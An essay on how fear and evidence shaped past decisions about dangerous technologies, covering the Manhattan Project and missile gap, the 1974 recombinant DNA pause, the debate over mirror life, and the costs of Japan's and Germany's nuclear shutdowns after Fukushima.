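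Firmer evidence comes from public sources. German journals published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many of them by people a bomb project would have needed. In Britain, the physicist Rudolf Peierls read these journals for the first few years of the war and was reassured because he saw no sign of a large project. He and Klaus Fuchs reviewed the latest papers in August 1942 and were again not much alarmed. Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never made such a study.

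By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress, and told the Americans. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely but could not consider the question settled while there were still definite reasons for doubt. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

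The Alsos mission, a team of Allied officers and scientists, followed the armies into Europe to look for German nuclear work. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the following spring, after the Allies had captured the German scientists and their materials.

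### Why the work went on, and why Rotblat left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, joined the atomic bomb project to deter Hitler. In a passage that Miller reposts in *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), Rotblat explains that he wanted the Allies to be able to threaten retaliation and never imagined them using the bomb, even against Germany.

In March 1944 Rotblat heard Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that this felt like the betrayal of an ally, while thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. He could also see how long the bomb was taking the Americans, so the Germans were unlikely to finish first. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he stayed for some months anyway because the Germans might have found a shortcut. When he learned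 late in 1944 that they had abandoned the attempt, he asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

No other scientist left for that reason. Rotblat later said that those who stayed most often told him they were curious whether their calculations were right. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. He thought most had no moral qualms at all. According to Popp and colleagues, the project had also become so large and expensive by 1944 that stopping it was hardly conceivable. So although fear of Germany had started the work, the people doing it now had other reasons to continue.

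Secrecy made it harder for anyone to follow Rotblat's example. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving, and they agreed on a cover story about his wife, who was still in Poland. Colleagues who had joined out of the same fear therefore never heard why he thought it no longer applied.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November President Eisenhower's advisory committee on defence against nuclear attack delivered the secret Gaither Report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957). The committee warned that by 1959 the American bomber force might be almost completely vulnerable to a Soviet missile attack. It considered the next two years critical and thought the risk would be unacceptable unless the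 country acted at once.

Daniel Ellsberg, a young economist, spent the summer of 1958 at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. He worked seventy-hour weeks. In a memoir that Belfield quotes, he recalls that he and a colleague, both in their late twenties, did not join the pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. Like Rotblat, he wanted to deter an attack. He told The Real News that he and his colleagues thought of the Soviet leaders as Hitler with nuclear weapons, so they assumed the Soviets would build missiles as fast as possible.

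Eisenhower, who had access to the evidence, doubted that there was a missile gap, but the analysts at RAND thought he was old and out of touch. The Army and Navy, working from the same limited data as the Air Force, believed that the Soviets had only a few missiles. Ellsberg's Air Force colleagues suspected the two services of lowering the number to hold down the Air Force's budget, and he heard the word "treasonous" used.

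The official numbers fell abruptly in 1961. The forecasts in the table come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The later figures come from intelligence estimates such as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Source of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, 1960 | 200 |
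| CIA forecast, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | 50 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Later estimate of first-generation missiles deployed | 4 |

Belfield, following Ellsberg's memoir, writes that the June estimate revealed that the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs. But according to State Department records, that estimate was 50 to 100, and analysts soon thought even this was too high. Ellsberg remembers hearing the figure of four in September, from someone who was not supposed to tell him. The United States had about forty ICBMs at the time.

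According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the forecasts were so far off largely because, until January 1960, analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, and readers took this as a forecast of how many they would build. This resembles probability neglect, because a possible outcome was treated as the expected one. But here the mistake was built into officials' calculations, so even a calm reader could have made it.

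The Air Force and some politicians also stood to gain from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and John F. Kennedy was running for president on the claim that the Republicans had let the country fall behind. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that nobody told Kennedy about the doubts over these estimates until he took office. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and told his son that what mattered was that the Americans believed it. In the winter of 1958–59 such boasts led the United States Intelligence Board, a new part of the National Security Council, to order a fresh assessment for the head of the CIA. The analysts who wrote it noted that little new evidence of Soviet ICBM development had appeared, according to the CIA (1975).

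Ellsberg thought the figure of four missiles disproved the idea that the Soviets were bent on conquest, since they had passed up their one chance to get far enough ahead to disarm the United States. But their first missiles were large and clumsy, so they may just have been waiting for better ones. A later estimate in the State Department's records was that they would have more than 200 ICBM launchers by mid-1964.

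The American build-up continued anyway. Ellsberg recalls that an official group reviewed the plan for 1,000 or more Minuteman missiles in light of the new numbers and asked whether that was enough, but not whether it was too many. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, privately thought he could justify about 400. According to Ellsberg, McNamara settled on 1,000 because he expected Congress to revolt at anything less.

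### Was it a mistake to race?

Belfield thinks the United States would not have made either effort when it did without so many experts arguing for it and working on it. Since neither rival was making a similar effort, he concludes that the American efforts mainly brought dangerous weapons forward, the atomic bomb by perhaps a decade and ICBMs by about five years. If the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, the great powers might have found it easier to agree on controls.

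The decade is a guess that assumes no other country would have built a bomb first. There is better evidence that the American project helped create the next rival. Von Hippel (2024), in *Not just Oppenheimer*, reports that Stalin started a nuclear weapons programme in 1943 because his spies had told him about the American and British one, and made it a top priority after Hiroshima.

One reader of Belfield's essay objected that he was judging with hindsight. In 1939 nobody knew what Germany would do, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been catastrophic. A little algebra shows how strong this reply is. Let *p* be the probability that a rival is racing, *B* the harm that building the weapon prevents if it is, and *C* the harm that building does if it isn't. Building is worthwhile when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when

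*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *B* is nine times *C*, a probability above 10% is enough. Szilárd had good reason to think *B* was enormous, so he didn't need to believe a German bomb was likely.

Belfield largely accepts this and says the scientists were arguably right to start. He still objects that better information would have been valuable and that neither build-up stopped when it arrived, and these objections are harder to answer. By 1944 Germany was losing the war, so *p* and *B* were both much smaller than in 1939. Groves nevertheless carried on as if any remaining doubt justified the work. That implies a threshold of zero, which the formula gives only if *C* is zero, meaning that building the bomb when there was no race would do no harm. As a general fighting a war, he may not have thought it was his job to count that harm.

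Another reader pointed out that two stories of overestimated rivals don't show that people usually overestimate them. People also underestimate rivals. American experts thought a Soviet atomic bomb was unlikely before 1953, according to Houghton, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Belfield, who wrote his essay with AI researchers in mind, replied that he meant it as a cautionary tale, not a claim about how often such mistakes occur.

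### What checking would have cost

Checking on Germany's atomic research took few resources. Peierls needed little more than a supply of journals and the time to read them. The Alsos mission was bigger, but according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, it had only seven operations officers and thirty-three scientists by the summer of 1944. That was about one person for every 3,000 then working on the bomb. Even so, Groves did not set up a dedicated intelligence group until late 1943, more than a year after the project began.

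No check at the start could have settled whether Germany would build a bomb, though. Until about mid-1942, German and American reactor research was at a similar stage, and Germany might still have decided to pursue a bomb. The Americans needed to keep checking and to decide in advance what they would do if the findings changed.

Groves was right that failing to find a project doesn't prove there isn't one, but it should still make one seem less likely. Suppose Allied officials thought there was a 50% chance that Germany had a crash programme, and a 90% chance that their spies and scientists would have spotted such a programme. Finding nothing would then lower the probability of a programme from 50% to about 9%. That is just below the 10% threshold in the example above, but if *B* were 99 times *C*, the threshold would be 1% and carrying on would still make sense. An official who did this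 calculation might have made the same decision as Groves, but he would have had to say how much harm he thought the bomb could do.

Physicists could judge the German papers better than generals could. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, noticed a paper that suggested German researchers were far behind, although he warned that it might be a deception. But most of the scientists who had joined the project out of fear of Hitler, and so most needed to know how far Germany had got, never saw the intelligence. The officials who did see it had other reasons to finish the bomb.

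Checking on the missiles was much harder. The United States did not get full satellite coverage of the possible Soviet sites until September 1961, and only a handful of people at RAND were cleared to know about the satellites. Ellsberg couldn't pass on what he had learned without his colleagues losing their access. But the analysts could have compared old forecasts with what had happened since. In late 1957 the CIA expected about 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and the Air Force expected 500. By early 1960 the CIA had cut its forecast for the end of that year to 36, and the Soviets actually deployed two. Forecasters who keep lowering their numbers like this should start to question their next forecast too.

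The Gaither committee also wanted earlier warning of an attack and bombers that could take off within minutes. These measures would have protected the country whether the Soviets had four missiles or four hundred, and they gave the Soviets less reason to expand their arsenal than a thousand new American missiles did. The measures had a small *C* in the formula, so they made sense even for someone who doubted there was a race. The sense of urgency made it easy to treat all the committee's proposals alike, although only some depended on the missile gap being real.

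### Bohr's hope

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr visited Los Alamos after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, and began to worry about an arms race with the Soviet Union. Governments would not normally let foreigners inspect their industries and military preparations, but he thought they might agree if the alternative was an atomic arms race that endangered everyone. In the summer of 1944 he urged Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to raise the matter with Stalin before the bomb was ready, and suggested that scientists from different countries could make the first contact.

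Bohr was hopeful without being optimistic, as philosophers use those words. He told Roosevelt that the necessary concessions were hardly conceivable unless every country got a guarantee of security in return. Roosevelt showed interest, but Churchill vetoed the idea and said that Bohr should be locked up, or at least be told that he was close to committing "mortal crimes". Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so telling him would have given away less than Churchill feared.

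Von Hippel concludes that Bohr was right to worry. The arms race Bohr feared did come, but his hope for cooperation remains untested because nobody tried his proposal. Stalin might have refused inspections, or agreed to them and cheated. Hope also affected scientists differently. A physicist who believed that the bomb could force nations to cooperate had a new reason to finish it once Germany was no longer a reason to build it. Rotblat, who often talked with Bohr over the morning news, came away more worried about an arms race and left the project.

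In June 1945 scientists at the Chicago laboratory took up Bohr's concerns in the Franck Report. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race inevitable, and proposed demonstrating the bomb to other countries first. Officials asked Oppenheimer and three other senior physicists whether a demonstration could end the war, and the four replied that they could not think of one that would. Von Hippel objects that the officials asked only about Japan, not about what the Soviet Union would conclude from an attack.

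### Frightening the public into control

After Hiroshima, many of the project's scientists tried to win public support for international control of atomic energy. They founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists, which had about 3,000 members at its peak, according to *Nuclear Protest Movements*. Inkstick reproduces a November 1945 statement in which scientists at Oak Ridge, where the project had enriched uranium, said that atomic power could make life "immensely better" or destroy it entirely. But most of the campaign's publicity was about destruction.

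Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, shows that campaigners against atomic weapons spread fear deliberately. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Harold Urey began a magazine article in January 1946, "I write this to frighten you." The office manager of the Chicago group advised a speaker to scare the audience a little and "incidentally" give them some science. *Reader's Digest* described an imaginary attack that left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing. The campaigners were terrified themselves, and they believed that terrified citizens would demand the abolition of atomic weapons.

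Bohr disliked this approach and wanted more emphasis on what cooperation could achieve. David Lilienthal, chairman of the new Atomic Energy Commission, complained in 1947 that people too scared to think would not get anywhere, and called fear "an unreliable ally". Boyer notes that Lilienthal had his own reasons for stressing the benefits of atomic energy.

The scientists did win one fight at home. In October 1945 the government backed a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic research and sent people who broke its secrecy rules to prison for up to ten years. Scientists from the main laboratories met senators three times a week, according to Garisto, and by the end of November President Truman had withdrawn his support for it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a civilian commission instead. Von Hippel counts this as a success, while Boyer thinks it created only the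 appearance of civilian control. It's hard to attribute the result to the frightening articles, because the scientists were also lobbying in person on a subject they knew better than anyone in Congress.

The scientists' campaign for international control of the bomb failed. After the first Soviet test, Truman approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and the public overwhelmingly supported him. A year later Eugene Rabinowitch, who had helped lead the campaign, wrote that it had left Americans "half-educated", because they had learned that the bomb was terrifying but not that negotiation was the best way out. Many had ended up hating the Soviets or wanting more bombs. Boyer goes further and partly attributes the arms race to the terror the scientists had cultivated.

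An agreement on international control needed Stalin's consent, but the president could order a bigger bomb by himself, so frightened people who wanted something done would naturally turn to the bomb. Still, Boyer probably gives the scientists too much credit for the fear. Hiroshima, the Soviet test and the discovery that Klaus Fuchs had been spying for Moscow would have alarmed Americans even without articles in *Reader's Digest*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) partly blames the scientists' failure to support their own campaign fully. We can't test which explanation is right, because we can't observe how Americans would have responded to a more hopeful campaign.

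A later episode suggests that fear can also help bring about controls. In the 1950s scientists warned that nuclear tests were spreading radioactive strontium, and volunteers in St. Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth, in which it was easy to measure. Boyer says the resulting public alarm played a crucial role in the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing above ground. The Cuban Missile Crisis the year before had also frightened the governments. Campaigners were now asking for much less than world control of atomic energy, and each government could comply while keeping all its bombs and testing new ones underground.

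## Biologists' pauses on recombinant DNA and mirror life

Biologists have twice tried to limit their own research before it harmed anyone, whereas the atomic scientists campaigned for controls mainly after they had built the bomb. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments in gene splicing, and in 2024 a group of them asked that no one ever create mirror life, a kind of organism that several of them had hoped to make.

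### The 1974 letter and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, which produces recombinant DNA. They usually grew this DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to give *E. coli* DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people. Berg thought the danger far-fetched but couldn't rule it out, so he put the experiment off.

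By 1973 the technique had become much easier, and other researchers began to worry too. One fear, according to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, was that altered *E. coli* might transmit cancer. In April 1974 Berg met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in July *Science* published their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until scientists had tried to evaluate the hazards and had resolved some of the open questions. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes these as experiments involving animal tumour viruses and experiments making bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The eleven who signed included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA.

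The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and reports that many scientists protested but everyone observed it.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* begins with the technique's "remarkable potential" and possible hazards. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that a few experiments should still not be done. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary good practice, while the riskiest permitted ones needed sealed laboratories. Researchers also had to use biological containment, meaning bacteria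 too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this scheme into detailed rules in June 1976. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had been among the most worried, spent more than a year engineering a crippled strain of *E. coli*. In 1977 he told the NIH that even the standard laboratory strain posed no real danger, because it survived so poorly in the gut. Specialists in infectious disease reached a similar view at a meeting that June. Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, then tested the original fear directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and feeding the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

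The NIH relaxed its rules at the end of 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most experiments needed only routine precautions. It never abolished the rules, but in August 2026 it proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce bureaucracy for low-risk research (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

### Was the pause worth it?

Berg and others regarded Asilomar as a success. The pause lasted about seven months, researchers learned what they needed to know, and a large biotechnology industry followed. On this view, researchers paused out of fear, used the time to learn, and lost little by waiting.

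Watson came to regret signing the letter. At Asilomar he was already arguing for an end to the pause, and by the late 1970s he was campaigning against the rules. He thought that scientists had alarmed the public over an imaginary danger and so invited politicians to interfere. He had some evidence of such interference. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried to stop recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT, and the city halted the riskier experiments for several months. Members of Congress introduced about a dozen bills to regulate the field in 1977, although none became law.

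Strict rules also restricted research for years after the seven-month pause ended. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard went to Porton Down, a British laboratory built for research on germ warfare, to try to clone the human insulin gene under high containment, but failed. That year a rival group got bacteria to make human insulin using synthetic DNA, which the rules did not restrict.

Watson was right that the danger was small, but nobody could have fed Rowe and Martin's bacteria to mice in 1974, and they ran the experiment only because of the alarm. His complaint about politicians is harder to judge, because Congress might have passed one of those bills if biologists had kept their doubts to themselves and the public had found out later. Supporters of Asilomar can't cite the lack of accidents as proof that the precautions worked, since the bacteria would probably have done no harm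 anyway.

Other critics thought the biologists had considered too few dangers. The Asilomar organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety and deliberately left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and then to lift it. The narrow agenda did help the participants agree within four days, which would hardly have been enough time to settle the ethics of human genetic engineering. But rules for preventing accidents don't stop a government from making a dangerous microbe on purpose. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while secretly starting a programme to use genetic engineering for weapons.

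### What mirror life is

Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. On its own it would work just as well as an ordinary bacterium. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because all the molecules would have to reverse at once, but a laboratory might eventually assemble one.

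A mirror bacterium would be dangerous because living things recognise each other's molecules partly by shape, and a right hand doesn't fit a left glove. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, set out the hazard in steps:

1. Bacteria regularly slip through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally kills them. It might barely notice mirror bacteria.
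2. The mirror bacteria could feed on nutrients that have no handedness. Ordinary *E. coli* can live on such nutrients, and the body contains enough of them for common bacteria to grow.
3. Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. They could spread through soil and water and keep infecting people, animals and plants.

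Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They doubted that containment would be enough, because laboratories have accidents and anyone who obtained a deliberately weakened mirror bacterium could reverse the weakening fairly easily. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could treat every forest.

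### How the scientists changed their minds

Biologists first warned about mirror organisms in 1992, but many found the idea attractive. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis suggested in *Regenesis* that mirror life would be safe to experiment with because it would not interact with other life. The same property later alarmed people, because such an organism would also have no predators. Church was one of the 38 scientists who signed a 2024 warning about mirror life.

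In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the journalist Stephen Ornes describes a workshop in February 2019 at which about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting, high-risk ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were a leading candidate. That year the foundation awarded two grants worth nearly $4 million for work towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

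Also in 2019, Ornes reports, Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned with catastrophic risks, began funding research by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt on biosecurity issues, including mirror life. Esvelt grew worried as the technology advanced. Open Philanthropy then brought people working on mirror cells together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists. The New York Times (2024) reports that the group spent weeks searching the scientific literature for evidence that the danger wasn't real. Vaughn Cooper, one of the evolutionary biologists, said they had all tried hard to "shoot it down" and failed.

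Most of the group were sceptical at first. Jonathan Jones, a plant biologist, said it took him a while to take the idea seriously. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell, which she still called "inherently incredibly cool", but she and her colleagues gave up the work.

Adamala's change of mind is better evidence than a warning from someone with nothing to lose, because she had good reasons to hope that mirror cells were safe. In the shock experiments, most people with such a motive leaned towards the comforting answer. But a funder that was already worried had convened the group, and scientists who stayed unconvinced had no reason to sign. The signatories say much more about the arguments that persuaded them than about how they felt. They became "deeply concerned" after the analysis, so their fear may have resulted from careful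 reasoning rather than caused it.

### The objections

David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. He told BBC Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, that several common antibiotics don't depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. He expects drug-resistant germs to be a bigger threat.

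The evidence on immunity is mixed. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies, but this does not rule out a strong response in some cases. Bacteria also carry chains of sugars called glycans, whose handedness varies more across species than that of proteins or DNA. The immune system might therefore notice a whole mirror bacterium more readily than a single mirror protein. The evidence on antibiotics so far supports the warning. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports early computer simulations in which few existing drugs looked likely to work. Even if Perrin is right about new antibiotics, they would do little for wild plants and animals.

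Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, objects mainly to the timing, arguing that mirror organisms are far beyond present science (Zhu, 2025). His group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. Since 2016 it has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, and is still years from succeeding. He fears that restrictions would hold back useful research, such as work on drugs that stay in the body longer, and warns against letting "concerns and anxieties" obscure people's judgement.

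Biologists paused some gene cloning in 1974, and four years later bacteria were making human insulin. This suggests that a short, narrow pause need not do much harm, but it is weaker evidence about a permanent ban. Zhu says it would have been premature to ban gene cloning long before anyone had used it to make insulin.

Zhu partly agrees with Adamala and colleagues. He thinks a ban on making anything that could endanger human health should be uncontroversial, and they want no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules. They disagree about when to restrict the steps between mirror molecules and a mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues would already stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or the full set of mirror proteins a cell needs. Zhu would wait until somebody builds an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts before deciding on rules. He thinks a mirror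 cell would still be so much harder to build that there would be time to act.

Waiting is safe only if that gap is long. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that regulators shouldn't draw the line just before the final bad outcome, because even a small breach would then endanger the world. Most estimates put a mirror cell 10 to 30 years away, which leaves time to write rules but also makes it tempting to delay them. The mirror ribosome is the hardest case, since it could speed up drug discovery and would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell.

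### Where the limits stand in late 2026

No government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on American research policy. The existing limits are mostly advice and conditions on funding. Several American funders have refused to pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* notes that Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the recommendations of Adamala and colleagues in September 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium, but Ireland found no sign of one in February 2026.

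The firmest limit so far is a July 2026 policy that bars US federal funding for a list of dangerous experiments, including, in a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms (United States Government, 2026). Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November as the effective date, though some of the detailed guidance isn't due until January 2027. It is unclear from the policy whether a mirror ribosome counts, and stopping privately funded work would require a new law. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, recommend starting on legislation and treaties now because they take so long.

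### What let evidence change people's minds

Berg's fear was specific enough to test. He worried about a particular bacterium carrying genes from a particular kind of virus, so Rowe and Martin knew what to feed their mice. The case against mirror bacteria also consists of definite claims, which Perrin can dispute one by one. The new American policy is much vaguer about other research and doesn't give researchers a specific fear to test. It applies to any microbe that can cause harm. It bars research that aims at or seriously risks one of seven broad outcomes, such as making the microbe more stable or changing which species it infects, if the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". In 2025 the government suspended 40 projects under an earlier order, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist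 who has long wanted stricter oversight of dangerous research, told 虎嗅网 that the policy could turn out either too strict or too lax.

The 1974 pause was also reversible. Researchers could resume their experiments, whereas nobody could recall a harmful microbe once it had spread. Suppose a line of research is worth 100 units if it is safe but has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 10,000. Going ahead gives an expected loss of 405 units (95 gained minus 500 lost), and a permanent ban gives zero. If a pause loses 5 units and a study during it shows whether the work is safe, the expected gain is 90 units, which is better than either alternative. If the study would show nothing, the pause loses 5 units with no benefit.

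The benefit of mirror bacteria is probably much smaller, because chemists can make mirror molecules without them. If the work were worth only 4 units and the study still used up 5, never making the bacteria would be better. This helps explain why the two groups asked for different things. Berg and colleagues wanted to stop until someone had looked into the hazards, without requiring proof of safety. Adamala and colleagues want nobody to create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

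Such evidence will be hard to get. Biologists in the 1970s could test altered *E. coli* in a secure laboratory, but the only complete test of a mirror bacterium is to make one. According to notes from a meeting of experts convened by the British government in January 2025, many of the risks will stay unclear unless mirror life exists. Partial tests are possible without a mirror cell. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for such experiments, on whether immune systems detect mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work. The case for a ban would be weaker if immune systems detected the molecules well. A poor immune response would strengthen it, but wouldn't prove that a whole bacterium could spread.

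Both groups also had few people to persuade. In 1974 only a small number of laboratories could do the experiments, and they depended on the same funders and journals. In 2024 the signatories knew of nobody still trying to build a mirror bacterium. Neither group was in the position of Szilárd, who thought that if he stopped, Hitler might get an atomic bomb first. But the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that further progress could make a mirror organism cheaper and simpler to build, so that more people could do it.

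## Nuclear power after Fukushima, and the cost of false alarms and missed warnings

Few people outside their laboratories depended on the experiments that the biologists paused, but nuclear power stations supply electricity to millions. A country that closes them has to generate the electricity another way or use less. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan did both, while Germany mostly burned more coal. Economists have since estimated how many people died because of the closures.

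### The accident and the evacuation

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami left about 18,000 people dead or missing in north-eastern Japan. The tsunami also flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station and disabled its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

The radiation has done little measurable harm. The Japanese government has attributed one death to it, that of a worker who developed lung cancer. In 2021 the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation reported that it had found no harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation. The true toll may be higher, because nobody could distinguish a small number of extra cancers from the many that occur anyway.

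The evacuation was much deadlier. More than 100,000 people left their homes, and authorities in Fukushima prefecture have attributed over 2,000 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster. Many of the dead were old, and some were hospital patients whom rescuers had moved in a hurry without proper care.

Fear of radiation didn't cause all of these deaths. The tsunami had destroyed some people's homes, and radiation did so little harm partly because people left. But rushing to evacuate hospitals and nursing homes was probably a mistake, because a few more days of low-level radiation would have been less dangerous than a long bus journey without a doctor.

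### Electricity prices and deaths in Japan

By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped. Utilities burned fossil fuels instead and raised electricity prices. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) investigated whether people then heated their homes less and died of the cold. Prices rose by different amounts across regions because some had relied on nuclear power much more than others. This let the researchers check whether people used less electricity, and more people died in very cold weather, where prices had risen most.

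They estimated that higher prices caused about 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. They compared this with an official count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, and concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The official count has since risen well above 1,232, but their estimate covers only those 21 cities. If high prices had the same effect everywhere, the national total would be about 4,600.

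This comparison doesn't show whether the shutdown was a mistake. Closing the other reactors could only prevent another accident, so the relevant comparison is with the number of deaths another accident would cause, multiplied by its probability. The government had also urged everyone to save electricity, so high prices may not be the only reason people used less. And the government could have kept the reactors closed while paying older people's heating bills.

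### Germany's phase-out

Germany closed eight of its seventeen reactors in 2011 and two more by the end of 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2020), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated what would have happened if these reactors had stayed open. They trained a computer model on hourly records of electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and power station output, then used it to predict how much each power station would produce in each hour with and without the phase-out. Comparing the years before and after the closures would not have isolated their effect, because Germany also more than doubled its renewable capacity between 2010 and 2017.

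The phase-out removed an average of 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year, more than a third of the nuclear total. Hard coal replaced over half of this, and imports and gas replaced most of the rest. These are the estimated costs:

| Yearly effect of the phase-out | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 1,100 deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| More expensive generation | 1.6 |
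| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Less risk from accidents and nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total | About 12 |

The total depends heavily on the $7.9 million value that the researchers gave to each life, and falls to $6.4 billion if each life is valued at $3 million. Using readings from air pollution monitors near the power stations, they separately estimated the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion instead of $8.7 billion, although this estimate covered fewer pollutants and only people living within 20 kilometres. If the phase-out led Germany to build renewables faster, the total would be about $10 billion. In the version published in an economics journal in 2022, Jarvis and colleagues lowered their estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, so the figure of 1,100 deaths may also be too high.

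A cautious government might still pay this much to avoid a catastrophe. Jarvis and colleagues therefore calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the phase-out to break even, a threshold like the 2% for the minister's precaution. They assumed the reactors would otherwise have closed ten years later, by 2032. At $12 billion a year, the phase-out would cost about $250 billion over 21 years. The highest estimates of the cost of the Fukushima accident are about $750 billion, so the chance of a similar accident in Germany during those years would have to be one in three.

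The real chance was much lower. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world has a 50% chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its chance over 21 years comes to about 1% at most. Even if the phase-out cost only €3 billion a year, the break-even chance would be roughly 10%. An accident in Germany could be worse than Fukushima, where the wind blew much of the fallout out to sea, but it would have to cost about ten times as much as Fukushima to justify even a €3 billion-a-year phase-out.

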